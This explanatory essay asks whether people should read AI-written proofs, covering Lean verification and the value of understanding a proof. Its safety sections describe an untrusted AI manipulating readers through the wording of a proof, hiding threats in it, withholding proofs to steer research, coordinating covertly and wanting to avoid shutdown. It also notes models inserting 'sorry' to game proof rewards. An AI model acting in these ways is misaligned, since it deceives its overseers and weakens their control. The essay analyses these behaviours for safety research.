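# Whether people should read mathematical proofs written by AI: understanding against safety

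## What a proof gives, and how a computer checks one

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and volunteers certified it as correct within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it would have taken far longer. Whether people ought to read such a proof depends partly on what proofs are for and partly on how a computer can check one without anyone reading it.

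A proof is an argument that a mathematical statement must be true. It starts from axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, and proceeds by rules of inference that lead from true statements only to other true statements. A statement remains a conjecture, even if everyone believes it, until someone proves it and it becomes a theorem.

Almost nobody writes a proof out all the way down to the axioms. A proof in a journal is prose with formulas in it. It cites earlier theorems and skips steps that the author expects a competent reader to fill in. A referee has to decide whether the remaining detail is enough. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, points out that this decision is subjective. Strictly speaking, an argument with a small, repairable error is not a proof, but mathematicians usually count it as one.

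### Formal proofs and the kernel

A formal proof removes that element of judgement. Its author writes it in a fixed logical language so that a program can check every step. Logicians showed in the twentieth century that most conventional methods of proof, and perhaps all of them, reduce to a small set of axioms and rules, so in principle nearly any proof can take this form. Writing one is tedious. Every inference and every line of calculation needs a justification from earlier definitions and theorems, as the introductory tutorial for Lean explains, and those need justifications too. Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people write and check formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013. Other proof assistants include Rocq, Isabelle and Mizar, but most of the recent AI work uses Lean.

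A very small theorem is enough to show how it works. If "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. In Lean:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the formal statement, the theorem as written in the formal language. It starts from two propositions, p and q, and a proof of "p and q" named h, and its conclusion is "q and p". The second line is the proof. It joins the right half of h, which proves q, and the left half, which proves p, in that order.

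Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as a piece of data of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking types, much like the check that stops a program from adding a number to a name. If the writer had put the two halves in their old order, the second line would have produced a proof of "p and q", which has the wrong type, and Lean would have rejected it. The check doesn't depend on what p and q are about.

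A proof assistant's kernel is the part that accepts or rejects each logical step. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of code, according to *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian's (2026) notes on a lecture at MIT. The small size matters because only the kernel has to be reliable. People seldom write proofs as explicitly as in the example above. They use tactics, which are programs that search for the missing steps and assemble the proof. A single word in the code can start a long search that the writer never sees. A tactic with a bug usually produces a proof that the kernel rejects.

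A kernel can have bugs too. One remedy is to have different people write separate checkers in different programming languages, and to run the same proof through several of them. This now takes little time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, part of a public comparison of such checkers, lists 63 seconds as the fastest time for re-checking all of Lean's main mathematical library, which is 112 million lines long in exported form.

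The kernel always checks a proof relative to axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Lean comes with three. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second applies when a mathematician groups objects treated as equivalent, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, and makes them equal in the resulting collection. The third allows a writer to pick an element from any nonempty collection without specifying which. Writers can add further axioms, and a false one would undermine every proof that relies on it, so Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on and lets anyone inspect the list, as the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* describes.

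Freer and Subramanian compare this arrangement to cryptography, where one party often has to convince another that has no reason to trust it. It can do so with a certificate, which lets a checker confirm an answer without trusting whoever produced it. A formal proof is a certificate for its theorem. The kernel's result means the same even if the person or program that found the proof was careless or dishonest, or if no human ever looks at the proof, in which case it is an unread certificate.

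### Mathlib, and what the kernel cannot check

The example about "and" needs no background, but a theorem about prime numbers or the packing of spheres does. Real numbers, limits and integrals have to be defined in Lean before anyone can state such a theorem. Most of this groundwork is in Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems on which most Lean proofs rest. In August 2026 Mathlib had 770 contributors and contained 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically (Rothgang, 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). Only 28 maintainers can accept new material, and experts audit the definitions and statements.

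Once a theorem is in Mathlib, anyone can apply it without understanding its proof, since Lean checks that they apply it correctly. Mathematicians were already using proofs they had not read. No researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* observes, so mathematicians have tended to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. With Mathlib, they can rely on the kernel's check of the proof instead.

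No kernel can check whether the formal statement is the theorem that people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and a newcomer might write it in Lean as the claim that no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy that equation. Lean will process this statement without reporting an error. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. If a mistake instead made the statement true but much too easy, the result would be a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People therefore need to compare the formal statement with the intended one, even if they don't read the proof.

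### How a language model comes to write Lean

A language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next from a very large body of text, and it can produce Lean code just as it produces English or other programming languages. Plausible code may still be wrong, so the proof assistant has to check it. In the set-up that Freer and Subramanian describe, the model works as an agent with the same tools as a human user. It drafts a proof and runs Lean on it. Lean returns error messages and a list of what remains to be proved, the model searches Mathlib for a lemma that might fit, and it tries again, for as long as its operators are willing to pay. The kernel's yes or no also gives developers a clear signal to train models on, which ordinary mathematical prose does not. A model rewarded for accepted code will sometimes try to avoid proving the theorem, for instance by inserting the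 keyword "sorry", which Lean allows as a placeholder for a missing proof, although the gap then shows up in the list of axioms. The method still yields real proofs, some of them long. In February 2026, a project to formalise a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions took in a single AI-generated contribution of more than 50,000 lines, with no placeholders left in it.

### Being convinced and understanding

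So a computer can settle whether a proof is correct, but people may still not understand why the theorem is true. Even in arithmetic that needs no computer, someone can check that a result is correct without understanding why.

Take the number 2⁶⁷ − 1. The seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne had claimed that it was prime. In 1876 Édouard Lucas demonstrated that it was composite, that is, a product of smaller whole numbers, but he did so without finding any of them, as PrimePages' *193707721* records. Then in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole presented this to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society:

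2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

He is said to have worked out both sides on the blackboard without speaking and sat down to applause. *Hunting Prime Numbers* quotes the classic version of the story, which Eric Temple Bell published in 1951, almost half a century after the event. The silence may be an embellishment, but the arithmetic is beyond doubt.

Cole's two factors are an excellent certificate. A doubter can check them with one long multiplication, without trusting Cole or knowing how he found them, whereas accepting Lucas's result requires following his argument. But checking every digit of the product doesn't explain why 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime and 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not. The factors also don't help with the next number on the list. Perhaps there is no deeper reason to find for 67 in particular, but the factors wouldn't reveal one if it existed.

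Now take the sum of the first n odd numbers. 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and the pattern suggests that the answer is always n². One could go on adding for a week and become very confident of this without seeing any reason for it. The reason is in this picture:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The top left corner is a square of one cell. The three cells marked 2 wrap round it to make a square of side 2, the five marked 3 wrap round that, and the seven marked 4 complete a square of side 4. Enlarging a square of side k to side k + 1 takes k cells along one edge, k along the other and one for the corner. The total is 2k + 1, which is always the next odd number. After n steps the square has side n, so it has n² cells.

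Someone who has seen this can do things that someone who only believes the formula cannot. Asked for the sum of the first n *even* numbers, they may notice that each even number is one more than the corresponding odd number. The n extra cells fit along one side of the square as another column, making an n by n + 1 rectangle, so the sum is n(n + 1). In the sense that matters for AI proofs, understanding an argument means being able to explain, adapt, extend and teach it, as well as knowing that its conclusion is true.

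The difference between the two examples does not depend on who or what produced them, since Cole was human and a machine could draw the squares. A formal proof of the odd-number formula would most likely use induction, checking the case n = 1 and then showing that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². That equation expresses the strip of new cells in symbols, and a reader who looked could find the strip there. A reader who learned only that the kernel had accepted the proof would know that the formula is true but would have no picture of why.

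### Two demands

One demand on a proof is that people should understand it, and on this view a proof that has only passed the kernel is unfinished. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, issued in 2026, says that proofs provide both understanding and the highest degree of certainty, and treats both as things mathematicians have an interest in preserving. A formal proof supplies the certainty but may supply very little understanding. The post on Computational Complexity says, "I'm not sure what we gain by formalizing proofs besides certainty". It asks whether a reader would be satisfied by a Lean proof that they could not understand of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but that no method can find quickly. Many mathematicians would say no. Philosophers disagree about what understanding consists in, but the practical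 loss is easy to see, because an idea that nobody has grasped is hard to apply to the next problem.

The other demand is that proofs by an AI system whose aims its developers cannot confirm should go only to a checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* already classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code, and it lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for its strictest procedure. Those precautions protect the software and the machine it runs on, since a hostile file might exploit a bug in a checker or damage the computer. The safety argument extends the same caution to the reader. Most theorems have many valid proofs, and the author chooses which one to give, as well as its names, order and comments. Any of these choices might affect what a reader goes on to believe or do, and the kernel doesn't check for such effects. In the purest version, an imagined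 AI called a provability oracle, the proofs go only to a checker and people learn just whether the AI has proved a given theorem. How much they would miss depends on the theorem. If Cole's audience had heard only that such a checker had confirmed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, they would have learned nothing beyond what Lucas had told them in 1876, and they would not have had the two factors. For the sum of the odd numbers, people would have had a correct formula but no explanation to help them with the even numbers.

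## Why an untrusted AI's proof might be kept from readers

The case for leaving an AI's proof unread starts with doubt about the AI's aims. Developers can train an AI system to behave as they want, but they can't confirm what aims, if any, it has acquired along the way. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), by Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, discusses how people might use such a system. One commenter on the post suggests that the AI to worry about would not hate people, but might want to turn the solar system into a hard disk full of theorems. Such an AI could be an excellent mathematician, but it would also have a reason to prefer that people give it more computers and never switch it off.

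The AI may also be far better than its readers at choosing words. The argument depends only on this possibility, however much AI text sways people today. People can guard against tricks they can imagine, but an author much cleverer than they are may have others that nobody has thought of, so no list of warning signs would be complete. Another commenter is unworried, because more intelligence will help the people containing an AI as much as the AI itself. That may be true of security in general, but here their extra intelligence would presumably come from another AI, and people who had an equally capable AI that they trusted could have asked it for the proof instead.

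A theorem with one proof has endlessly many, so the author's skill with words matters in choosing among them. The writer can always add an unnecessary lemma, and twenty independent lemmas can be arranged in more than two quintillion orders. The kernel would accept any of these proofs. Christiano imagines a valid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that also encodes a threat, which frightens people into giving the AI more influence. A participant in the discussion explains that the danger is a correct answer in which the AI has turned every remaining choice against the reader.

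Threats and flattery in a proof don't affect a checker, because they don't change the rules it applies. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a programme for controlling advanced AI on proof checking, since no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and checking a proof takes little computation. A checker with a bug might still accept a bad proof. Some of Christiano's critics go further and claim that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out any reliable checker, but they confuse checking a proof with searching for one. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a disproof, so a program that searches for proofs will sometimes fail to find one. A checker only has to go through an existing proof and reject it if a step fails.

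If an untrusted AI may have goals that it could advance by influencing its readers, and it has many ways to word a proof, the safest reader is a machine that words can't influence. This reasoning works for proofs because a machine can check them. It doesn't work for most other writing, such as advice on economic policy, which is useful only if a person reads it.

### The retreat to one bit

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* reaches the same conclusion, but starts with an AI that can talk freely and then restricts it. Arbital was an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote this article with others as a dialogue between Alice, who keeps proposing safer systems, and Bob, who keeps finding fault with them. The second half is still in note form.

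Alice first proposes an AI that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle, as opposed to a genie, which carries out orders in the world. This gives up a great deal, because Bob hopes a well-behaved advanced AI could act to protect people from dangerous ones, and an oracle can only advise. The gain in safety is also unclear. The AI will stick to answering questions only if its developers have managed to give it that goal, and if people use it to get the design for a genie, they face the same danger as before. Bob says that an oracle that was just 0.01% safer than a genie, or 99.9% as hard to build, wouldn't be worth the loss.

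Alice therefore relies on confinement instead of the AI's goals. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link for the answers, and then adds layers of simulation so that the AI knows nothing about the machine it runs on. It now can't act directly. Bob doubts that people can foresee everything a much cleverer system might try. More importantly, he objects that somebody still reads the answers, and the AI can manipulate that person. Alice offers not to tell it about humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code.

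Alice next limits the answers to a few bits, each a yes or a no, and fixes when they arrive so that a delay can't carry a message. The AI can then no longer explain its answers. She would ask it which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. But nobody could check the answer, and one word of bad advice on that question could be disastrous. Alice thinks the AI can't coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet, whereas people would honour a bargain with it. Bob is sure it can coordinate with them, in which case any answer might steer the world towards a hostile future AI.

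Alice's last step removes the need for trust. People choose a theorem in advance. The AI writes a proof from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, which suffice for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then thermite destroys the verifier. Alice has now given up asking questions that aren't precise mathematical statements, learning theorems that people didn't think of themselves, and reading the proof. Bob agrees that the system might work.

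Withholding the proof might work because people can list everything the AI is able to do to them. If the theorem has no proof, nothing the AI writes can make the verifier output a 1. If the theorem has a proof, the AI can either supply one or not. The AI may send the verifier millions of lines, but their wording has no effect on the output. That output can't be restricted further, since an AI that output nothing would be no help. *Safe but useless* (Yudkowsky, 2016) proposes a rock as an ideal model of maximum safety and minimum usefulness.

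### Questions with checkable certificates

Theorems are one case among many in which a simple program can quickly check the evidence for a yes answer, called a certificate, even if finding that certificate is extremely hard. Computer scientists call this class of questions NP. The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) gives the example of a large Sudoku, where checking a completed grid is much easier than completing one. Timetables and the factors of large numbers are also easier to check than to find. Christiano's proposal covers all these questions. The AI gives its certificate to an automatic filter, and people learn only whether it passed.

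A standard trick recovers the certificate from a series of yes-or-no answers. This makes the answers useful even to a school that needs the timetable itself, not just confirmation that one exists. For example, people can ask whether Cole's number, 2⁶⁷ − 1, has a factor greater than 1 and below 200 million. The AI gives the filter 193,707,721, the filter does the division, and people see a yes. They ask again with a limit of 100 million and see a no. The smallest factor must lie between the two limits, and by halving the gap each time they find it in fewer than thirty questions.

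People who wanted a proof from the AI would first find the length of the shortest one it can produce, then ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and continue one digit at a time. Their questions would determine every digit of the proof, so the AI would have no opportunity to pick a persuasive version.

When people see only whether a checker accepted the AI's proof, the AI can't fake a yes, but a no has several possible causes. The theorem may be false, or it may be true but have no proof from the chosen axioms. A proof may exist that the AI couldn't find, or that it found and withheld. People can also ask for a proof of the theorem's negation, and if the checker accepts one, that settles the question. If the AI proves neither, they still don't know whether the theorem is true.

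A dishonest no would do little damage in the search for Cole's factor. The halving would end at a number that doesn't divide 2⁶⁷ − 1, and anyone could discover this with one division. The damage could be much worse in the search for a proof, because the AI could deny having a short proof to lead people to a longer one that it preferred them to read. The longer proof would be valid, and nothing about it would look wrong.

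Christiano hoped to prevent this with incentives. A new AI would handle each question and care most about its own reward. Since only a yes would earn the reward, none would hold back a proof it had. Commenters replied that the AIs might coordinate without communicating, if each worked out that the others were in the same position and that all would gain if one eventually got free. Christiano answered that an AI that valued its immediate reward highly enough would gain nothing by giving it up. He later conceded that nobody knew how to prove such a claim about a rational agent, and added that the scheme "doesn't work at all". So although people can trust each yes, they have no guarantee that the AI didn't influence the text they end up with.

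Complexity theorists showed around 1990 that a checker can verify far more if it can ask an untrusted prover a series of partly random questions. In principle, it can then confirm many "no" answers as well. But the AI could still fail to answer, and people couldn't tell whether it was unable or unwilling.

### What one true bit is good for

Bob agrees that Alice's system might be safe, but immediately adds that it is now useless. She suggests asking it whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, and he asks how that would save the world. She says the system could advance mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but he thinks MIRI's own research would have advanced by a week or perhaps a month. Its researchers hardly ever knew exactly which theorem they wanted, and most of their work was thinking theorems up.

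Yudkowsky compares the system to a pair of scissors wrapped in so much foam rubber that they can only cut clay. The scissors are probably safe, but nobody knows how to do enough good by cutting clay. An agreement to build only provability oracles would not solve the problem either. *Relevant limited AI*, another article in the same series, argues that people could not coordinate well enough to keep such an agreement indefinitely, and that an oracle has no obvious use that would stop someone else from building a different kind of AI.

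Many useful inventions fail the standard of saving the world, but a more ordinary test is possible now that Alpöge and Claude have proved Alice's example. Peter Boyvalenkov, who directs the mathematics institute of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, says in an interview reported in Таралеж's *Как AI може да застраши дигиталната сигурност* that a computer has checked the proof, but that no version exists yet that a person can read and understand. For now, most mathematicians are roughly where Alice's system would have left them. They know the answer is yes but have no explanation.

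According to Boyvalenkov, hundreds of results in number theory can now drop the condition "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true". He expects no direct practical consequences, because everyone had long been working as if the hypothesis were true. He thinks the real new value will be in the ideas of the proof. In Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), Sophie Schmieg concludes that the result means "nothing at all" for cryptography. Programmers who need large primes for encryption keys must know roughly how many random numbers to try before they find one, but they could already work that out from the prime number theorem, proved in 1896.

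So Bob was about right on this theorem. But the Riemann Hypothesis is a poor example for Alice, because nearly everyone already believed it. Learning that a theorem is true is more useful when people are unsure and a decision depends on the answer. Suppose engineers have written a control program for a railway and want to know that it never sends two trains onto the same stretch of track. They can state that theorem before consulting any AI, and they need the assurance more than the ideas in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro, who call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, have higher hopes for theorems about what a system can't do. If people could state the right ones, a single yes or no would be very valuable. But Bob's complaint that researchers seldom know what to ask for is a strong reason to doubt that they could.

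### Asking for a design

Alice also suggests that the AI could propose theorems itself, for instance by showing researchers the form of a "tiling agent", MIRI's term for an AI that can build successors without losing its goals. Bob is now very worried, because people would have to study what the AI showed them, and it would have many ways to influence the design of future AIs.

In a more cautious version, people specify what a program, a chip or a molecule has to do, and the AI finds one and proves that it meets the specification. This would answer the charge of uselessness well, since engineers could use the results without having to think up deep theorems. But they can't build anything if the filter reports only that some design meets the specification. They need the design itself, and because many designs will usually qualify, the AI chooses which one they get. So the filter again has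 to let out content from the AI, and this time people intend to use it.

A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't protect against anything the specification leaves out. Suppose the specification asks for a program that alphabetizes a list of names without losing any. A program could do this and also send the list to a stranger. In Christiano's more dramatic example, a program correctly predicts the motion of galaxies but is also a destructive AI. Leaving such a program unread doesn't prevent the harm, which comes from running it. Reading it might even be safer, since a careful reader could notice the extra code, but that reader would also be exposed to anything else the AI had written there.

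People could tighten the specification to leave the AI fewer designs to choose from. They could also extract the design one yes-or-no answer at a time. In theory that would leave the AI no choice, but an AI that falsely answers no could still steer the search.

### Harm that an unread proof can still do

Some results are dangerous because they are true, since much of the world's digital security depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large primes. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that OpenAI's release of more than 300 mathematical results worried some of the world's leading cryptographers. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze told The Times that all public-key cryptography is in danger. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă* relays his estimate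 that breaking it is mathematically no harder than the Riemann Hypothesis was.

The public evidence is weaker than the alarm suggests. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports talk of results too dangerous to publish, but this is unconfirmed so far. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) is more substantial. It says AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, after which the US National Security Agency urged government agencies and businesses to upgrade immediately. But government cybersecurity agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat.

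Whether hiding the proof of a dangerous theorem would help depends on what the proof contains. Suppose an AI proved that P equals NP, meaning that any solution that is quick to check is also reasonably quick to find. Analysts at the brokerage K33, quoted by The Block, say that a method for working out private Bitcoin keys would then have to exist. But they also cite the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who has long argued that such a proof might not be of much use. It wouldn't necessarily show how to build the method, and the method might be too slow to run. Learning only that P equals NP would frighten people and set many of them searching for a method, but it wouldn't give anyone access to a wallet. If the proof spelled out a fast method, people could use it to break into a great many wallets, and secrecy would limit the damage. The proof would be just as dangerous if an honest person had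 written it, so this reason for secrecy doesn't depend on distrusting the author.

An AI that can only say yes or stay silent also keeps some influence through its silences. Suppose researchers are considering two ways to build a safer AI, each depending on an unproved theorem. If the AI proves one theorem and withholds its proof of the other, the researchers will probably choose the approach whose theorem was proved. The AI would then have chosen their direction without telling them anything false. A commenter on the Arbital dialogue makes the general point that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble. People can limit this influence by deciding beforehand which questions to ask and what to do if no proof arrives, but this makes it harder to change course when they learn something new.

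The AI has much more influence if it also picks the theorems, and a company that decides which results to publish has a similar power. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told The Times that AI companies had published many solutions but none about encryption, and that he thought they were probably hiding such work or selling it to the government. He inferred this from the lack of published results, but outsiders who see only those results have little other evidence.

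People can also harm themselves by asking for the wrong thing. Christiano raises the possibility that almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity. If people then asked for any cure at all, they would probably get a lethal one, even if the AI didn't influence the choice. People can make the same mistake when they state a theorem. The railway engineers might write a formal statement that treats each train as a point with no length. Their program could satisfy that statement and the checker would output 1, but one train could still run into the back of another. The mistake is in the formal statement, which is short and which the engineers wrote themselves, so reading the proof would be a slow way to find it.

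## Deciding what the proof is wanted for

Whether an unread certificate is good enough depends on what people plan to do with the theorem. The railway engineers wanted to know that two trains would never collide, and they had no use for the ideas in their proof. A number theorist who hears that the Riemann Hypothesis is true mostly learns what she already believed, and she wants to know how anyone could prove it. People can usually decide what they need the theorem for before they worry about what an AI might have put in the text.

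### Proofs as a source of understanding

Mathematicians who argue that a proof should do more than establish truth often start from William Thurston, a topologist who won the Fields Medal in 1982. His essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) discusses the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation, and people argued about the proof for years. Thurston thought they did so because they wanted to understand why four colours were enough, which the calculation didn't explain, and that the argument had little to do with doubt about the result. He compared this to newcomers to computing who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise they didn't really want the list. "What we are producing is human understanding,"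 he wrote, in a passage that *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) takes as a starting point.

This is easy to agree with but hard to apply without a definition of understanding. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, treats it as a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, and can also find the proof again and find others like it. If a teacher says a student understands complex analysis and a colleague asks what that means, the teacher will probably describe the problems the student can solve.

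Avigad illustrates the difference with two proofs of one theorem. Diophantus, a Greek mathematician of late antiquity, noticed that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². In general, if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. School algebra is enough to prove it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can multiply out both sides and see that they agree. If the letters are 2, 1, 3 and 2, the right-hand side is 4² + 7². But it is a mystery how anybody thought of the right-hand side.

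The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i² = −1. Multiplying a + bi by its mirror image, a − bi, gives its norm, a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so multiplying a number with norm 5 by one with norm 13 gives 65 as a sum of two squares. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, whose norm is 4² + 7² = 65.

A reader who has followed this can also see why Diophantus found two answers. The mirror image of 3 + 2i, which is 3 − 2i, also has norm 13, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which gives 8² + 1². If the reader replaces i with a square root of −2, the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. For example, 3 is 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 is 3² + 2 × 1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2 × 4².

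Lean's kernel would accept either proof, but someone who knew only that it had accepted one would have no reason to think of a² + 2b².

On Avigad's account, understanding comes in degrees and depends on the task. He accepts that this leaves ordinary talk of understanding a concept vague. But it makes the choice about a proof more practical, since people can ask which abilities they need and whether they need this proof to get them. Avigad also allows that algorithms, neural networks and whole communities can have these abilities, so an AI might understand its proof very well while people understand none of it. Collas stipulates that "understanding" means human understanding. Someone who wants people to read AI proofs needs that stipulation, or at least needs to say why people should have the abilities themselves.

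### Would mathematics survive an oracle?

Yehuda Rav gave one reason in "Why Do We Prove Theorems?" (1999). He imagined an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical proposition. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) recount in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that he thought it would fulfil the dream of those who see mathematics as formal deduction, but would also doom the subject. Mathematicians invent their concepts and methods while looking for proofs, so if they could ask the oracle instead, they would stop inventing them.

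Rav's oracle is more powerful than Alice's, but his complaint helps to explain Bob's. Bob said that researchers rarely knew exactly which theorem they wanted. If Rav is right, they find out by trying to prove things, so if they relied on yes-or-no answers instead, they would gradually have fewer questions to ask.

The argument is much weaker against a single certificate. People who learn that a theorem is true can still look for a proof, and knowing that one exists helps. A guest on Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* says that mathematicians already do this when a proof doesn't explain its conclusion, and that they celebrate new proofs of old theorems almost as much as new theorems.

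In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, recalls announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of a conference slide. He hoped a young mathematician would pick it up and write out the theory, but later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive to do so. An AI that announces thousands of correct theorems could have the same effect on a much larger scale, unless mathematicians start to reward people for explaining results that others found first.

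Bessis thinks the reward system worked well while people did the proving. His best-known work solved a classical conjecture in his field using a definition from another of his papers, which he never submitted to a journal. Finding the definition was the hard part, but the theorem made his reputation, which he considers normal. A hard theorem used to be good evidence that its author had come up with a new concept, because a human author had to understand the proof. Universities could therefore hire people for their theorems and get the concepts as well. An AI can prove a theorem without producing any concept that people can use, and its proofs often leave the main ideas unclear.

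Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, describes the same split as a loop. Mathematicians use their understanding to choose which questions and definitions to try. Their investigations produce theorems and proofs, which he calls the residue of the work. Other people then read the results, relate them to what they know, repair them and teach them, and so develop the understanding needed to choose the next questions. Machines are now very good at producing the residue and can also take over the checking, which he considers the easier half of the responsibility. The reading and teaching still take people years, and if nobody pays for that time, the results won't lead to the understanding needed for new questions.

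He says he wouldn't bet against an AI one day choosing good definitions too. Someone would still have to recognise a good choice as good, but an AI that could choose definitions well could presumably also rank them. It would then be deciding the direction of mathematics as well as filling in the proofs, and people who hadn't read its work would be badly placed to object.

### Is correctness even necessary?

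Weatherall and Wolfson go further than Thurston or Rav. They claim that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have "epistemic value", meaning that the proof does what mathematicians want proofs to do.

They argue that correctness is not sufficient, because a correct proof may establish something trivial, or something about structures unconnected with the rest of mathematics. A program could go on deriving such theorems for ever. And if a theorem is interesting but no mathematician can understand the proof, they argue, the proof doesn't contribute to what mathematicians are doing.

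They cite famous mistakes to show that correctness isn't necessary. In 1895 Henri Poincaré published the paper that founded algebraic topology, the study of shapes through algebra. It was full of errors, and he wrote five supplements without fixing them all. At one point he claimed that any three-dimensional space that matches a sphere on a certain algebraic test must be a sphere. This was false, and the mistake led him to a counterexample and then to a more careful version of the claim, the Poincaré conjecture. Topologists worked on that conjecture for a century, and their work led to several Fields Medals.

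An obvious objection is that Poincaré's argument wasn't a proof, so it can't show that a proof needn't be correct. Weatherall and Wolfson largely concede this. They agree that a wrong argument can't justify a belief by itself, and that mathematicians need a correct one in the end. They find the value in the whole process of trying, failing and revising rather than in the finished text. That seems right as a description of research, but it makes the claim that a proof needn't be correct less surprising than it first sounds. It also doesn't help someone who has a wrong proof and needs a correct one.

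Their thesis is also about mathematicians, and they allow that proofs have other uses. They grant that just knowing that a theorem is true can be valuable, because people can use it to prove something else. They call AI-generated text "essentially sterile" until a mathematician engages with it, but they accept that it can then stimulate new ideas, much as a colleague's paper does. Their argument gives mathematicians a reason to read AI proofs, even when that means reading text written by an untrusted AI.

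The number theorists Andrew Granville and Michael Harris put more weight on the mathematical community. Granville asks whether mathematical culture will always play some part in accepting a proof, however foolproof the formal system. Harris argued in a 2019 essay that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't need to be formalised, since mathematicians treat it as the start of a conversation and not as a finished object. But a whole community can accept a mistaken proof, and a kernel is useful for finding the mistake because its checks don't depend on anyone's reputation.

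After the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, some philosophers made understanding part of the definition of a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, propose that a proof has to be shareable, intelligible and a source of insight for people. By that definition, Alpöge hasn't released a proof. This may be a good use of the word, and it fits how mathematicians talk about each other's work. But the definition doesn't affect what anyone can do with the file. Even if it isn't a proof, it is still excellent evidence that the theorem is true, which is all some people want.

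### When the truth is enough

In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved a theorem that begins "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true". It concerns li(x), a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to x. If the hypothesis holds, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the estimate is wrong by less than

√x · log x / 8π

where log is the natural logarithm. Up to 10⁴⁰ there are roughly 10³⁸ primes, far too many to count one by one. Schoenfeld's bound at that point is less than 4 × 10²⁰, so the formula gets about the first seventeen digits right.

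For decades nobody knew for certain that this bound held. Now they do, and they didn't have to read a line of Alpöge's proof to find out. In Lean the step would look something like this, with `ErrorBound` standing for Schoenfeld's inequality and `rh` for the proof of the hypothesis:

```
theorem schoenfeld (h : RiemannHypothesis) : ErrorBound := ...

theorem error_bound : ErrorBound := schoenfeld rh
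```

The last line uses 17 million lines of code through the two-letter name `rh`. If someone replaced `rh` with a different proof of the same statement, nothing else would have to change. The hundreds of other results that assume the hypothesis can drop that assumption in the same way, and so can every theorem that depends on one of them.

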